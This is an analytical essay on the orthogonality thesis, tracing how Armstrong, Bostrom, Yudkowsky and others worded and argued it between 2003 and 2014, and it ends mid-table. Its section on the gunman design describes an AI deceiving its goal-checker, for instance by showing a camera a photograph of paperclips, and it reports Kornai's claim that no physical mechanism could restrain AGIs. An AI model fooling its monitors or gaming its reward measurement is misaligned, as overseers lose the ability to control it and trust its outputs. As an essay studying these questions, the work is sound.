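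After the thought experiment, a critic can't object only that such an agent would be too complicated for people to design, and must explain why the goal itself makes the agent impossible. It would be surprising if a goal like making paperclips did so, since an unlimited planner could presumably design physical machines for all sorts of other purposes.

Even if the super-agent succeeds, the agent it creates might not be what the thesis requires. The most effective agent possible might still not be very effective. It might also achieve the super-agent's goal without sharing it, just as a factory owner can get paperclips from workers who only want their wages. The best physical paperclip maker might be a machine whose final goal is to obey orders. Armstrong doesn't rule this out, because he asks for an agent that accomplishes the super-agent's goals.

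### What someone who denies the thesis has to accept

Armstrong then lists what he thinks people who deny the thesis are committed to. They have to say that there is some goal G for which all of the following are true:

1. No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
2. Someone with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design one.
3. A human society that was determined to design one would also fail, even with a million years, vast resources and great knowledge of AI.
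4. A rich human society that was determined to achieve G could not do it.
5. No alien society could do it either.
6. No reinforcement learning could train a highly efficient real-world intelligence to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce such an intelligence.

Armstrong calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", but adds that the rest follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. If an agent cannot exist, then design, training and evolution cannot produce it. The claims about achieving G follow because Armstrong treats a society that acts like an agent as an algorithm, so a society that pursued G effectively would be an efficient algorithm with goal G.

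A commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that the longer list does not make the thesis harder to deny. Someone who thinks that most goals are secretly as self-defeating as wanting to be stupid can accept all seven claims. The list helps only if one of the later claims is independently implausible, since that would count against the first claim too.

Armstrong says the claim that a determined society could not achieve G seems to contradict everything we know about human nature. People have put enormous effort into strange projects, such as building pyramids. But he suggests in a footnote that a powerful being could motivate a society to design an algorithm by promising great rewards for success and threatening to destroy everyone if they fail. A society that pursued G itself under such a threat would have survival as its final goal, and G would only be a means to it. So a critic could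 agree that the society would achieve G and still deny that any efficient agent could have G as a final goal. The same commenter argued that human societies are poor evidence for a wide range of goals, because they would accept very few goals in the long term.

Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong makes denying the thesis sound bolder than it is. Someone who denies it only has to claim that there is at least one goal no efficient agent could have, which is much less bold than picking an arbitrary goal and claiming that no efficient agent could have it.

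But the restricted thesis can hold despite a few exceptions, so a critic would have to defend the first claim for a large or important class of goals, which is harder than defending it for a single unnamed goal. Armstrong's argument would have been stronger if he had described the denial of his thesis this way.

### From "trivially true" to "seems true"

Armstrong was more confident about theoretical agents in his 2012 draft than in the paper he published in 2013.

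| Point | Draft, 2012 | Published paper, 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals that AIXI can have | Any goal, because every goal is equivalent to a utility function | Any measurable goal, by means of a reward signal |
| Example without AIXI | None | An adviser like Laplace's demon |
| The thesis in the extreme theoretical case | "Trivially true" | "Seems true" |
| Burden of proof | The thesis counts as established until someone gives a G and strong arguments for it | No such remark |

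The comments probably prompted some of these changes. Armstrong thanked the commenter who had written "False" and promised to see what he could rescue. Another commenter objected to the phrase "trivially true", arguing that nobody had found an agent design that uncontroversially did what Armstrong needed.

The draft's argument about utility functions would have covered every goal if it had worked. Armstrong claimed that one can always describe an agent that makes finitely many decisions as maximising some utility function. A moral rule, for instance, could become a function that equals 1 if the agent always decides correctly and 0 otherwise. But a designer who doesn't know which decisions are correct cannot build an agent from this function. And if every agent maximises some utility function however it behaves, we learn little about what an agent wants from knowing that it has one. Measurable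 goals are a narrower class, but it is clear how to give them to a machine that maximises reward.

Removing the remark about the burden of proof was also an improvement, because a lack of known counterexamples does not establish a claim about nearly all goals. One commenter thought that Armstrong did not need to defend a thesis at all, and that the burden of proof fell on people who believe extreme intelligence reveals something about an agent's goals.

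Armstrong did, however, strengthen the claim in the abstract. In the draft, he wrote that the paper shows that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. In the published abstract, he wrote that they can exist "in our universe", and included "physically possible real-world agents" among them. He still argued for the physical agents with the thought experiment about the super-agent, which he had hardly changed.

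## Armstrong's argument that people could build such agents

An agent can be physically possible even if people could never build it, so Armstrong needed further arguments about buildable agents. In his 2012 draft, he claimed that if people can build human-level AIs, they can build them with "more or less any final goals". In the 2013 paper, he claimed only that there would be "extremely little constraint" on the goals of such AIs. He made the same change for superintelligent AIs. He kept his exceptions for goals that are too complex or that refer to the agent's own intelligence in both versions.

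Armstrong admits in the paper that his arguments do not "prove" the restricted thesis for agents that people could build, though he thinks they "certainly raise its likelihood". To justify the draft's wording, he would have needed a way of building an AI for nearly every goal. He offers a collection of methods instead, each of which could give an AI some goals that the others may miss, and he doesn't argue that together they cover nearly all goals. He says the weaker claim keeps nearly all the practical implications of the stronger one.

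He did not make the change everywhere. A passage he added in 2013 still describes his position as "if we could build an AI, we could build one with any goal".

The new phrase is also ambiguous. According to *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, Armstrong probably meant that few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but the more natural reading is that high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any motivation. Nothing in his paper supports this second claim.

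Armstrong's wording also leaves the source of the constraint unclear. In his general statement, he says that *high intelligence* hardly constrains an agent's goals, but in his statements about AIs that people could build, he says that there is hardly any constraint at all. If people could build AIs only by copying human brains, the general statement might still be true, because the method would limit the goals of stupid and clever copies alike. But the claim about buildable AIs would be false. His arguments are about methods of building AIs, so they have to support this second, stronger claim.

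The draft also contained a "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", a claim about likelihood named after the practice of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Armstrong expected this thesis to narrow as researchers learned how AIs would work and whether designers could give them the goals they wanted. He thought it would "likely have pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs. But he added that people would still be able in theory to build an AI with any goal, which was the claim he was defending.

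Armstrong dropped this part from the paper. In its place, he observes that a specific team will build the first AIs by specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow range of goals. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### Methods for human-level AI

Armstrong defines a human-level AI as one that can do any task at least as well as an average human. He suggests counting only tasks that people can do over the internet, to avoid questions about robot bodies. The AI would have to be able, for example, to compose ironic limericks, find the best deal on a Halloween costume and debate the role of religion in politics. He assumes that such an AI is possible, since otherwise the thesis would have no useful content.

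The easiest case is an AI with a separate utility function, which engineers could replace without changing anything else. The function has to be prescriptive, meaning the AI's program contains it and acts on it. A descriptive function only summarises preferences an agent has for other reasons. An economist might describe a shopper's choices with a formula, for example, but editing the formula would not change what the shopper buys.

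According to *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), this clean separation occurs in model-based planning. A world model predicts the results of actions, a reward function ranks those results, and a planner chooses the best plan. Engineers can replace any of the three without affecting the others. Armstrong knew that many designs do not work like this, so he looked for arguments that would cover them too.

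One of these starts from human beings. If a person has some goal and people can program an AI, Armstrong thinks it is reasonable to assume they can build a human-level AI with a similar goal. This is clearest for a whole brain emulation, which is a digital copy of a particular person's brain, because the copy would have that person's motives. For other designs, he reasons that evolution has already produced minds like ours, that designers will probably imitate the only general intelligence they know, and that human goals are the easiest for them to understand.

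Human goals vary a great deal. Armstrong's examples include saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who eat parts of their own bodies, and he notes that crowds used to enjoy public executions. He concludes that people could build an AI with any goal that even one human has ever had.

This list probably exaggerates the range of final goals. A firefighter may fight fires only as a means to save lives, earn a salary or impress her family. Armstrong says shortly afterwards that instrumental goals seem far more varied in humans than final goals. A copied brain would also have all of its owner's other motives. A copy of a fanatical stamp collector would probably still love her children, so it would not care only about stamps.

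Armstrong suggests that engineers could get beyond human goals by making an AI's goals as changeable as a human's and then rewarding it for, say, increasingly saintly behaviour. They could also run societies of fast AIs under unusual social pressures. More speculatively, they might edit a goal directly. He imagines taking a charity worker obsessed with saving the lives of people he never meets, and replacing "saving lives" with maximising the number of paperclips in the universe.

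Armstrong presumably chose a worker with no personal contact with the people he saves because such a worker's goal is already fairly abstract. But the operation works only if engineers can find and replace the part of the worker's mind that holds his concern for lives. If that concern depends on his memories, his conscience and his ability to imagine suffering, there may be no such part, and removing the concern might leave him with no strong motive.

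### The gunman and the corporation

Armstrong also builds on his example of someone held at gunpoint. People solve equations, assemble cars and put sharks into tanks as means to other ends. If an AI could pursue these tasks as final goals, the range of possible AIs would be much wider.

Armstrong would build such an agent by putting the gunman and the victim into the same AI. The gunman is a component that checks whether the system is achieving goal G, and punishes or erases the victim if it is not. The victim is the component that does the thinking. It needs human-level intelligence, and it must care most about surviving or about something else that the gunman controls. The gunman can be quite stupid, since it only has to measure progress.

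A corporation is a gentler example. Employees will organise shipments or write press releases they disagree with because they want the money, and a reward signal could play the same role in an AI. Armstrong posted a version of the paper after a journal accepted it, and a reader pointed out that his footnote about a powerful being who motivates a society combines a threat with an offer, which could make a large difference to some agents. For instance, an AI that did not mind being erased would work only for the reward.

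With this design, engineers only need a separate component that measures G, and do not have to find or replace a goal inside the thinker. The whole system then has goal G by Armstrong's informal test, because it brings G about from many starting positions.

But it will do so only as long as the thinker finds achieving G easier than deceiving or disabling the checker. If the checker counts paperclips through a camera, a thinker with human-level intelligence might show the camera a photograph of a full warehouse. Armstrong says an internal reward would align the incentives "perfectly", but it would align them with the checker's measurement of G rather than with G itself.

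He adds that a thinker resembling a human would soon adopt G as its own goal, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors. The AI would then have G as a final goal in the ordinary sense, and engineers could remove the checker. This outcome would support his argument most strongly, but it is also the least certain, since many people work for decades without coming to value the work for its own sake.

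### Altering and combining AIs

His other methods start from AIs that people have already built. Flipping a few bits or adding bugs would give an AI new goals, but would probably make it less intelligent. Evolution or other improvements could then raise its intelligence again, though this would partly undo the change in its goals. Engineers could also build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the goals of another agent, even one that has died.

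Finally, people could join two AIs and have them negotiate a combined goal. Joining an AI whose goal is to make paperclips with one whose goal is to plant trees might produce an AI with both goals. Armstrong expects little loss of intelligence, because committees of two can work very well. His expectation is plausible for paperclips and trees, but less so if one AI's goal is to plant trees and the other's is to get rid of them.

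Only some of the methods need a separable goal component, a part of the AI that specifies its goal and that engineers can change without changing the rest.

| Method | Does it need a separable goal component? |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing a utility function | Yes |
| Copying a human brain | No |
| Rewards and social pressures | No, but the AI may come to want the reward itself |
| Replacing one goal in a human-like mind | Yes |
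| Threatened agent or corporation | Not in the thinker, but the system needs a separate component that measures the goal |
| Adding noise | No, but engineers cannot choose which goal they get |
| Anti-agent | Not in the agent it opposes, but someone has to give the anti-agent its own goal |
| Combining two AIs | No, if each can bargain for what it wants |

Copying brains and adding noise both work without a separable goal component, but copying brains produces only goals within the human range, and adding noise doesn't let engineers choose the resulting goal. To build an AI with a specific goal, such as making paperclips, engineers need either a replaceable goal or a reliable measurement.

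Armstrong concludes that people could "nearly certainly" build a human-level AI with any goal that humans can comprehend, though perhaps not with goals they can't. Even this limited claim goes further than his methods justify, because people understand many goals that no checker could measure, such as the happiness of a friend they will never hear from again.

### Convergence and Incompleteness

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable when it comes to superhuman AI, which he defines as AI that would exceed the best human at all or almost all tasks. People would have to reach it through some process, such as directed evolution or an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might not be able to produce every goal. He names two claims that would contradict the thesis:

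- Incompleteness: "there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by us could have".
- Convergence: "all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals".

By "small" he means smaller than the present range of human motivations. Convergence implies Incompleteness, because if every superintelligence had one of a few goals, there would be large categories of goals that none could have. The converse does not hold, because people could perhaps build a superintelligence with any goal that a human has ever had, but not with any of the vast number that no human could understand.

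In the draft, Armstrong defined Incompleteness as the claim that "some goals" were out of reach. A single unreachable goal would have made that claim true without contradicting a thesis about "more or less any" goal. The later wording, "large categories", fixes this mistake. It also makes Incompleteness harder to defend, because an opponent of the thesis who has one convincing example must now show that it belongs to a large category of unreachable goals. Armstrong does not say how large a category has to be.

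Armstrong begins his case against Convergence with its wording. He writes that it sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He then repeats the question about the chess computer and the hungry.

These two descriptions of Convergence are not equivalent, however, because agents can share a morality without sharing a task. A commenter on Armstrong's draft pointed out that moral agents can have all sorts of goals, such as being an athlete or a writer, as long as they respect each other's values. The chess question is also easier than the question about AI, because a chess computer can only play chess, whereas Armstrong's definition of AI requires an ability to achieve goals in varied situations. Chess computers still show that an agent can get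 much better at pursuing one goal without acquiring others, so someone who believes in Convergence has to explain why general ability would be different.

### Would designers be able to prevent it?

Armstrong's main argument against Convergence is that designers would try to prevent it. They would be less likely to get what they want if their AI ended up wanting something else. If their goals were immoral, they would program it not to care about morality. He says Convergence therefore requires all of the following for the vast majority of goals G:

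1. A superintelligence with goal G is possible.
2. Some agent with goal G is capable of building a superintelligence.
3. Whenever this agent tries to build a superintelligence with goal G, it fails, and the machine ends up with some other goal.
4. This happens even if the agent knows about the problem and tries to avoid it.
5. If the agent tries to become superintelligent by improving itself, it cannot keep goal G.

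Armstrong takes points 1 and 2 from his earlier arguments, so any gaps in those arguments carry over to this one. Point 5 is new in the published paper.

Determined people can fail to make something that is physically possible. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, which requires nuclear reactions they knew nothing about. The designers in Armstrong's argument are in a better position, because they can already build some kind of superintelligence and only have to give it the goal they want. But they might still fail if whatever made an AI superintelligent also changed its goals.

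A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested how this could happen. An AI might be unable to improve itself beyond a certain point without "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that are hard to formalise. The same ability might reliably lead it to decide that one particular goal is the right one to have. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show that this was very unlikely, not that it was impossible. The commenter thought even "very unlikely" was too strong.

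Armstrong then asked why philosophical ability should have this effect if mathematical ability would not. The commenter answered that how to make decisions and what to want are both questions about what one ought to do. The commenter added that, among the minds we know, those that can use philosophy to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals. The commenter also argued that philosophers dislike arbitrariness, so "the ultimate philosopher" might reject every goal as arbitrary except pursuing pleasure and avoiding pain.

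Another participant objected that abandoning a definite goal because it is arbitrary would not help an agent achieve it. The reply was that human beings may not have definite goals, and that if evolution almost always produces agents like us, perhaps those agents can acquire real goals only through philosophy. This reply is a reason to take convergence seriously for evolved AIs and copies of human brains, but a much weaker one if designers can give an AI a definite goal from the start.

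Armstrong also asks why design failures should lead to convergence rather than divergence. If designers try to give an AI goal G and fail, accidents and bugs might produce a wider range of goals than anyone intended. So the difficulty of giving an AI the right goal is not evidence for Convergence. A defender of Convergence has to identify a cause that would push different AIs towards the same few goals.

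Even if Armstrong is right, many superintelligences might still tend towards similar goals. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticises him for arguing only against the overly strong claim that convergence is bound to happen. That is a little unfair, since he also argues against Incompleteness, but he does not answer the weaker claim that goals tend to converge.

### Kornai, Gewirth and Waser

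Two writers whom Armstrong cites do propose a cause. In *Bounding the Impact of AGI*, Kornai (2013) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have at least as much autonomy and rationality as humans. He uses "autonomy" to mean the capacity for voluntary, purposive action, and "rationality" to mean the capacity to reason about the consequences of one's own actions and those of others. He argues that Gewirth's argument for the necessity of morality applies to any such agent, and that the agent would have to behave morally if someone can formally show that the argument is conclusive.

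In outline, Gewirth's argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978) runs as follows:

1. When I act, I treat my purpose as good.
2. I cannot pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My reason for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must accept that every other such agent has it too.

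If Kornai's argument works, it seriously threatens the orthogonality thesis. He defines his terms without reference to wisdom or goodness, so Bostrom and Armstrong could not reply that he has made morality part of the meaning of "intelligence". The argument would also apply to every possible agent of this kind, including those that nobody could build.

The third step is the most doubtful. A paperclip maker needs electricity and freedom from interference, so it has a reason to protect both. But it can do this without thinking that anyone has a duty to respect its needs. If it never claims a right, it has nothing to extend to others. Even if it did contradict itself about rights, it is unclear why this would change its behaviour, because the contradiction would not reduce the number of paperclips it makes.

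Kornai's conclusion is also different from Convergence. Agents that respect one another's freedom and well-being can still have many different final goals, including making paperclips by harmless means. His argument would rule out only goals that an agent could pursue only by violating other agents' rights, which is closer to Incompleteness. In a chapter version, *Bounding the Impact of Artificial General Intelligence*, Kornai calls his result a "one-sided bound" that would stave off some of the worst consequences of Bostrom's thesis. He says nothing there about how good the effects of AGI might be. He also argues that no physical safety mechanism could restrain AGIs, which is why he wants a mathematical guarantee.

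Mark Waser's view is closer to Convergence. He holds that any AI that starts out under some mild constraints is drawn toward certain moralities. Armstrong calls these moralities attractors, which are states that a system approaches from many starting points.

The condition about constraints matters because a designer who wanted an immoral AI might be able to violate them. Waser, in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, treats morality as partly something designers build in. He says they must decide early on how human-like to make an AI's self, including whether to require moral emotions that the AI can modify no more than humans can modify theirs. Without a good blueprint, he warns, the new self could threaten humanity's existence. If designers must choose whether to include moral emotions, they could presumably leave them out.

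Because of Armstrong's argument about designers, anyone who argues against the thesis from ethics must show both that a superintelligence would be drawn to morality and that nobody could design one to avoid it. *Arguments against the Orthogonality Thesis* relies mainly on meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true, but accepts that a full refutation in Armstrong's sense must also deal with practical implementation.

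### The Oracle

Armstrong also gives an argument that does not depend on what designers want. An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what a policy would lead to. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each available action would lead to and choose the one that best achieves G. Together they would make a superintelligent AI with goal G. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis has to believe that Oracles are impossible.

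Armstrong finds this hard to believe, because every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its actions anyway. If the thesis is false, people could build this general skill only into AIs with certain goals, and those AIs would lose it if their goals changed.

The combined system might be much less capable than an ordinary superintelligence if the Oracle only predicted the results of plans that the human-level AI thought of. If a plan has 20 steps, with ten options at each step, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, and an AI that asked about a million of them every second would need about three million years to check them all. The AI would do better to ask the Oracle which plan would produce the most paperclips. But the Oracle would then have to search for good paperclip plans itself, and a critic may doubt that people could build a superintelligence that would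 do this for any goal.

Someone who believes in Convergence could also accept that Oracles of Armstrong's kind are impossible. On their view, a superintelligence would have moral goals and might refuse to answer some questions, just as a chemist who can predict what a poison will do may refuse to tell a murderer. Armstrong's argument is strongest against people who think that superintelligent machines could be obedient tools but could never have bad goals.

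The argument also assumes that engineers can separate prediction from goals, much as they can replace either the world model or the reward function independently in model-based planning. It requires a human-level AI with goal G, so it doesn't cover any goal that Armstrong's methods can't give a human-level AI.

Armstrong has three remaining devices. In the first, a committee of human-level AIs supervises the superintelligence. In the second, people offer the superintelligence a reward for pursuing G for a day, switch it off before the reward is due, and repeat this with another copy. In the third, they give it goals in a fictional world so that they can trade favours there for its advice about the real one.

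On 13 March 2013, five days before he posted the accepted version of his paper, Armstrong posted an amendment to it on LessWrong. The amendment is addressed to people who think that AIs above a certain level of intelligence must converge in their motives. Armstrong suggests linking many AIs below that level into a "superorganism", which could have any particular goal and still be highly intelligent as a whole, just as a company can design an airliner that no single employee could. This would avoid convergence if whatever causes it operates only inside individual minds, but not if the cause affects any sufficiently intelligent system, including a society. The suggestion was not in the draft, and a footnote in the paper refers to the post for details.

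### Why Incompleteness is harder to refute

Armstrong concedes that his argument about designers works less well against Incompleteness, because it is more plausible that some types of goals are possible in theory but unreachable in practice. He can refute Convergence by showing only that people could build superintelligences with about as wide a range of goals as humans have, but to refute Incompleteness he must show that people could build ones with goals from every large category, including categories no human has ever cared about.

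His argument about designers hardly applies to those categories. He assumes that some agent already has goal G and can build a superintelligence, but his human-level methods would at best produce such agents only for goals that people can understand. If no agent has goal G, no one would be trying to stop a superintelligence from drifting away from it.

How superintelligence is built could also limit the range of goals. Suppose the only method that works is to copy the brains of brilliant people and let the copies improve themselves. The resulting superintelligences might differ as much as people do, so Convergence would be false. But perhaps none would ever want only paperclips, and Incompleteness could then be true. Armstrong's Oracle would offer another way to build agents with such goals, but only if people could build the Oracle without help from an existing superintelligence.

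How much this matters depends on which goals are unreachable. Armstrong's warning to designers stands if these are only goals that no human could understand, because a superintelligence could still have cruel or careless ones. If they include every goal that would lead a machine to harm people, the warning is unnecessary, no matter how many harmless goals are reachable.

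## Restatements in 2013 and 2014

Seven weeks after Armstrong posted the accepted version of his paper, Yudkowsky summarized the orthogonality thesis in two sentences on MIRI's blog. It is one of the five theses mentioned in the title of his post, which he describes as being about "purely factual questions about AI".

He writes that the space of possible mind designs is "huge enough to contain agents with almost any set of preferences". Such agents "can be instrumentally rational about achieving those preferences" and can have "great computational power". His example is a powerful agent that always chooses the option with the most expected paperclips.

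The number of possible minds does not by itself show that almost any preferences one could name must belong to some mind, although "huge enough" hints at that argument. A huge collection can still lack variety, as the infinite set of even numbers does in containing no odd numbers.

Yudkowsky replaces "final goal" with "set of preferences", which suits an agent that trades off several things it cares about. He also replaces "intelligence" with instrumental rationality and computing power. These don't quite cover intelligence in Bostrom's sense, which includes skill at prediction. A machine that believes singing to rocks turns them into paperclips might choose its songs very rationally, given that belief, and never make a paperclip. Yudkowsky's wording allows such a machine, though he surely did not have one in mind.

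He mentions only agents with great computing power, so like Armstrong he does not need Bostrom's exceptions for simple minds. He lists no exceptions and covers them all with the word "almost", so someone who knew only this version could not tell whether it excludes a few oddities or something important.

Yudkowsky drops even the "almost" in his next thesis, on instrumental convergence. He says that by the orthogonality thesis "you can always have an agent" whose final preferences include not doing some particular thing, such as taking people apart for their atoms. This inference is usually safe, because countless sets of preferences include an aversion to any given act, and a few exceptions to the thesis would not rule them all out. But it fails for some acts, since an agent that refused ever to make a prediction could hardly be intelligent.

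His inference that people can build a friendly AI is weaker, because the space of mind designs may contain a friendly AI that nobody will ever find.

### A version that includes stability

Yudkowsky gave a stronger version of the thesis in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper about how fast an AI could improve itself. He wrote that instrumentally rational agents exist for "almost any utility function" and that they are "mostly stable under reflection", meaning that they mostly keep their goals when they examine them and could change them.

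This version claims more than Bostrom's thesis, which does not require goals to last. "Mostly" could mean either that most of these agents are stable or that each is stable in most respects.

Yudkowsky defends the addition in a footnote with the same reasoning as Bostrom in 2003, and adds that a paperclip maker is "an expected paperclip maximizer, not an expected utility maximizer". The difference matters if the machine can rewrite its utility function. It could give itself a far higher score at once by counting grains of sand instead of paperclips. A machine that wants paperclips would have no reason to do this, unlike one that wanted a high score for its own sake. He applies the same reasoning to an AI with "nice" preferences, which would not throw them away to give its utility function some tidy logical property.

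The paper also contains a positive argument for the thesis, which Yudkowsky considers one of the strongest:

1. Suppose a system can answer the factual question of how many paperclips each action would lead to.
2. Connect its answers to motors, so that it carries out the action that leads to the most paperclips.
3. The result is an agent that seeks paperclips, and the better its answers are, the more powerful it is.

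Yudkowsky's argument resembles Armstrong's argument about the Oracle but assumes less. Armstrong connects his Oracle to a human-level AI that already has the goal, whereas Yudkowsky needs only a rule for picking the largest number. Anyone who thinks that only minds with certain goals can become very good at prediction will reject the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, and the rest depends on that step.

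### Bostrom's wording in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom restated the thesis in the seventh chapter of his 2014 book. He wrote "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal" and, after a colon, repeated the second sentence of the 2012 version unchanged, including "in principle" and both uses of "more or less".

| Point | Bostrom, 2012 | Bostrom, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First part of the thesis | "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary" | "orthogonal" |
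| Name for the exceptions | "weak constraints", then "qualifications" | "qualifications" |
| Warning about them | They "should not obscure the main idea" | They "must not be allowed to obscure the basic point" |
| Short summary of the thesis | Possible artificial intellects can "freely vary" | Intelligence and final goals are "independent variables" |
| Note that the thesis does not make goals easy to install | In a footnote | Absent |

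The 2014 wording is an improvement. The first sentence of the 2012 version was a stronger claim than the second, but the 2014 version contains only one claim because the words after the colon explain what "orthogonal" means. Armstrong's complaint that the thesis is literally false applied to the sentence Bostrom removed. Armstrong had quoted that sentence in full in his 2013 paper. Bostrom refers readers to the paper in his book but does not say why he changed the wording.

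The thesis no longer mentions possible agents, so readers have to tell from the surrounding text which agents it covers. Just before stating it, Bostrom again describes a graph on which every point is "a logically possible artificial agent".

However, the summary at the start of the chapter brings back the problem he had just removed. There he calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables" and says that "any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal", hedged only by "with some caveats". Armstrong had similarly described goals and intelligence levels as "independent of each other" in the abstract of his 2012 draft. Such language encourages a statistical reading, in which the summary is about which goals intelligent agents are likely to have, which the thesis itself does not cover.

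### What happened to "weak"

Bostrom kept all three of his exceptions in the main text of the book. He deleted the word "weak" rather than moving it to an endnote or replacing it with a milder word.

Lincoln Cannon had objected to the word "weak" in 2012, and he checked this passage first when he got the book. In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?*, he quotes the old and new texts and finds two improvements. Bostrom no longer calls the constraints weak, and he now mentions memory along with processing power as something an agent may need in order to "have" a set of motivations. The new text also settled Cannon's uncertainty about whether the 2012 article described two kinds of constraint or three.

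But the passage is not more cautious overall. In 2012, Bostrom wrote that each point on the graph is a possible agent "modulo some weak constraints", which made the exceptions part of the claim. In 2014, he made the claim without them and then said that some qualifications "could be added". He also warned readers more firmly not to make too much of these qualifications. He still treated the exceptions as minor, although he no longer said that they were.

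Cannon still thought that the exceptions ruled out huge regions of the graph. He suggested that Bostrom might mean the more modest claim that the goals of possible intelligent beings vary much more than we would guess from humans and other animals. No list of exceptions is likely to refute this claim, but it is too vague to replace the original. It could be true even if a superintelligent paperclip maker were impossible, as long as other strange goals were possible.

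Bostrom made larger changes to the defence of the thesis. He moved his replies to critics of Hume and his discussion of Parfit's example from the main text of the article to endnotes in the book. In the book's main text, he says only that the thesis may seem problematic because it resembles some long-disputed philosophical positions, and that it should become more credible once people see that it is narrower than they are. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, Danaher found little difference between the arguments in the two works.

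The book makes a small change to the reply about minds so alien that they have no beliefs or desires. It drops the condition that someone could build such a mind to pursue "any given final goal". This partly answers Danaher's complaint that the reply restates the thesis, but it leaves the reply incomplete, because an alien mind without beliefs might still be limited to one goal.

### Short summaries

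Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and Bostrom gave the least cautious version of the period in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2013). They respond to people who think that advanced AIs will be more moral than we are because they are more intelligent. They answer that intelligence and motivation are "logically orthogonal axes" along which possible artificial intellects "can vary freely". They do not qualify this with "more or less" or mention any exceptions.

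Muehlhauser and Bostrom conclude from this that the supposed connection between intelligence and morality is "sheer anthropomorphism". That does not follow, because greater intelligence might still tend to make AIs more moral even if an intelligent and immoral AI is logically possible. They add that it is easy to find intelligent people who are immoral and unintelligent people who are thoroughly decent. Like Armstrong's list of famous scientists, these examples cannot show that intelligence and morality are unrelated.

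The LessWrong wiki also had an entry on the thesis. An old, undated copy, which cites Bostrom's article but not his book, begins by stating that an AI "can have any combination of intelligence level and goal". Under the heading "Pathological Cases", it then lists pairings that "cannot exist". Taken literally, this contradicts the opening statement, but "pairings" describes the exceptions more exactly than Bostrom's "more or less any final goal".

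The entry's two examples are an AI that wants to be as unintelligent as possible and one that wants to use as few resources as possible. The second example is new, and such an AI might switch itself off immediately because thinking uses electricity. Both agents could probably exist for a moment, though, so "would not last" would be more accurate than "cannot exist".

The wiki's editors also had trouble with the wording. According to the entry's revision history, an anonymous editor who had checked the paper changed the section defending the thesis because of a "wrong quantifier". Someone later added that goals and intelligence levels "can vary independently of each other", which moved the entry closer to the wording Bostrom had dropped.

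*Superintelligence 9*, a November 2014 post for an online group reading Bostrom's book, was more careful. It quotes the thesis word for word and condenses the exceptions into two: simple agents may be unable to have some goals, and agents with desires about their own intelligence might alter it. The second is broader than Bostrom's example of wanting to be stupid, because it also covers agents that want to become smarter. The post also includes a separate question about whether people should expect some correlation between the intelligence of AIs and their final goals.

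### All the versions compared

| Version | Agents | Intelligence | Goals | Sense of "could" | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Artificial superintelligences | Far above human | Two examples | "Perfectly possible" | None stated |
| Yudkowsky, 2006 draft | Minds and optimization processes | Mostly above human | No range stated | Ability does not imply motive | None stated |
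| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011 draft | AI designs | No range stated | Good or evil | A clever AI need not want to become hostile | "Most" minds keep stable goals |
| Armstrong, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis* | Superintelligences | Far above human | Nearly any | "Can have" | Perhaps goals not based on utility functions |
| Bostrom, 2012 | Possible agents | More or less any level | More or less any | "In principle" | Three "weak constraints", next to the thesis |
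| Armstrong, 2012 draft | Possible agents, then AIs that people could build | High | More or less any | Can exist; people can build them | Two, inside the thesis |
| Armstrong, 2013 | The same | High | More or less any | Can exist; "extremely little constraint" on what people can build | Two, inside the thesis |
| Yudkowsky, *Five theses*, 2013 | All possible mind designs | Rational, with great computing power | Almost any set of preferences | "Theoretically contains" | None listed |
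| Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013 | All possible mind designs | Instrumentally rational | Almost any utility function | "There exist" | None listed, but only "mostly" stable |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2013 | Possible artificial intellects | No limit stated | No limit stated | "Logically" | None |
| LessWrong wiki, undated | AIs | Any level | Any | "Can have" | Two examples, in a separate section |
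| Bostrom, 2014 | Logically possible artificial agents | More or less any level | More or less any | "In principle" | The same three as in 2012, no longer "weak" |

The biggest change came when the thesis was named. Earlier texts give examples or criticise a bad inference, while all the later ones make a claim about nearly every goal. Most of the later ones also allow some exceptions. Bostrom lists his next to the thesis, Armstrong includes his in it, Yudkowsky uses the word "almost", and the wiki entry has a section on pathological cases.

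*Why We Need Friendly AI* breaks this pattern by allowing no exceptions. It appeared online in December 2013, between Bostrom's two more careful statements, so the hedges did not grow steadily stronger or weaker. They depended more on the kind of text. Bostrom and Armstrong spelled out their exceptions when they set out the thesis in detail, while texts that used it only in passing to make another point reduced the exceptions to a word or omitted them.

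## How strong a claim the thesis makes

Hedges and exceptions determine which pairings of intelligence and goals the thesis covers, but not what it claims about those pairings. The statement that a machine "could" be brilliant and care only about paperclips may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it says | What would refute it | Where it appears, 2012–2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possibility | An agent with almost any pairing of intelligence and goal could exist | A large class of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have | Bostrom, Armstrong, Yudkowsky |
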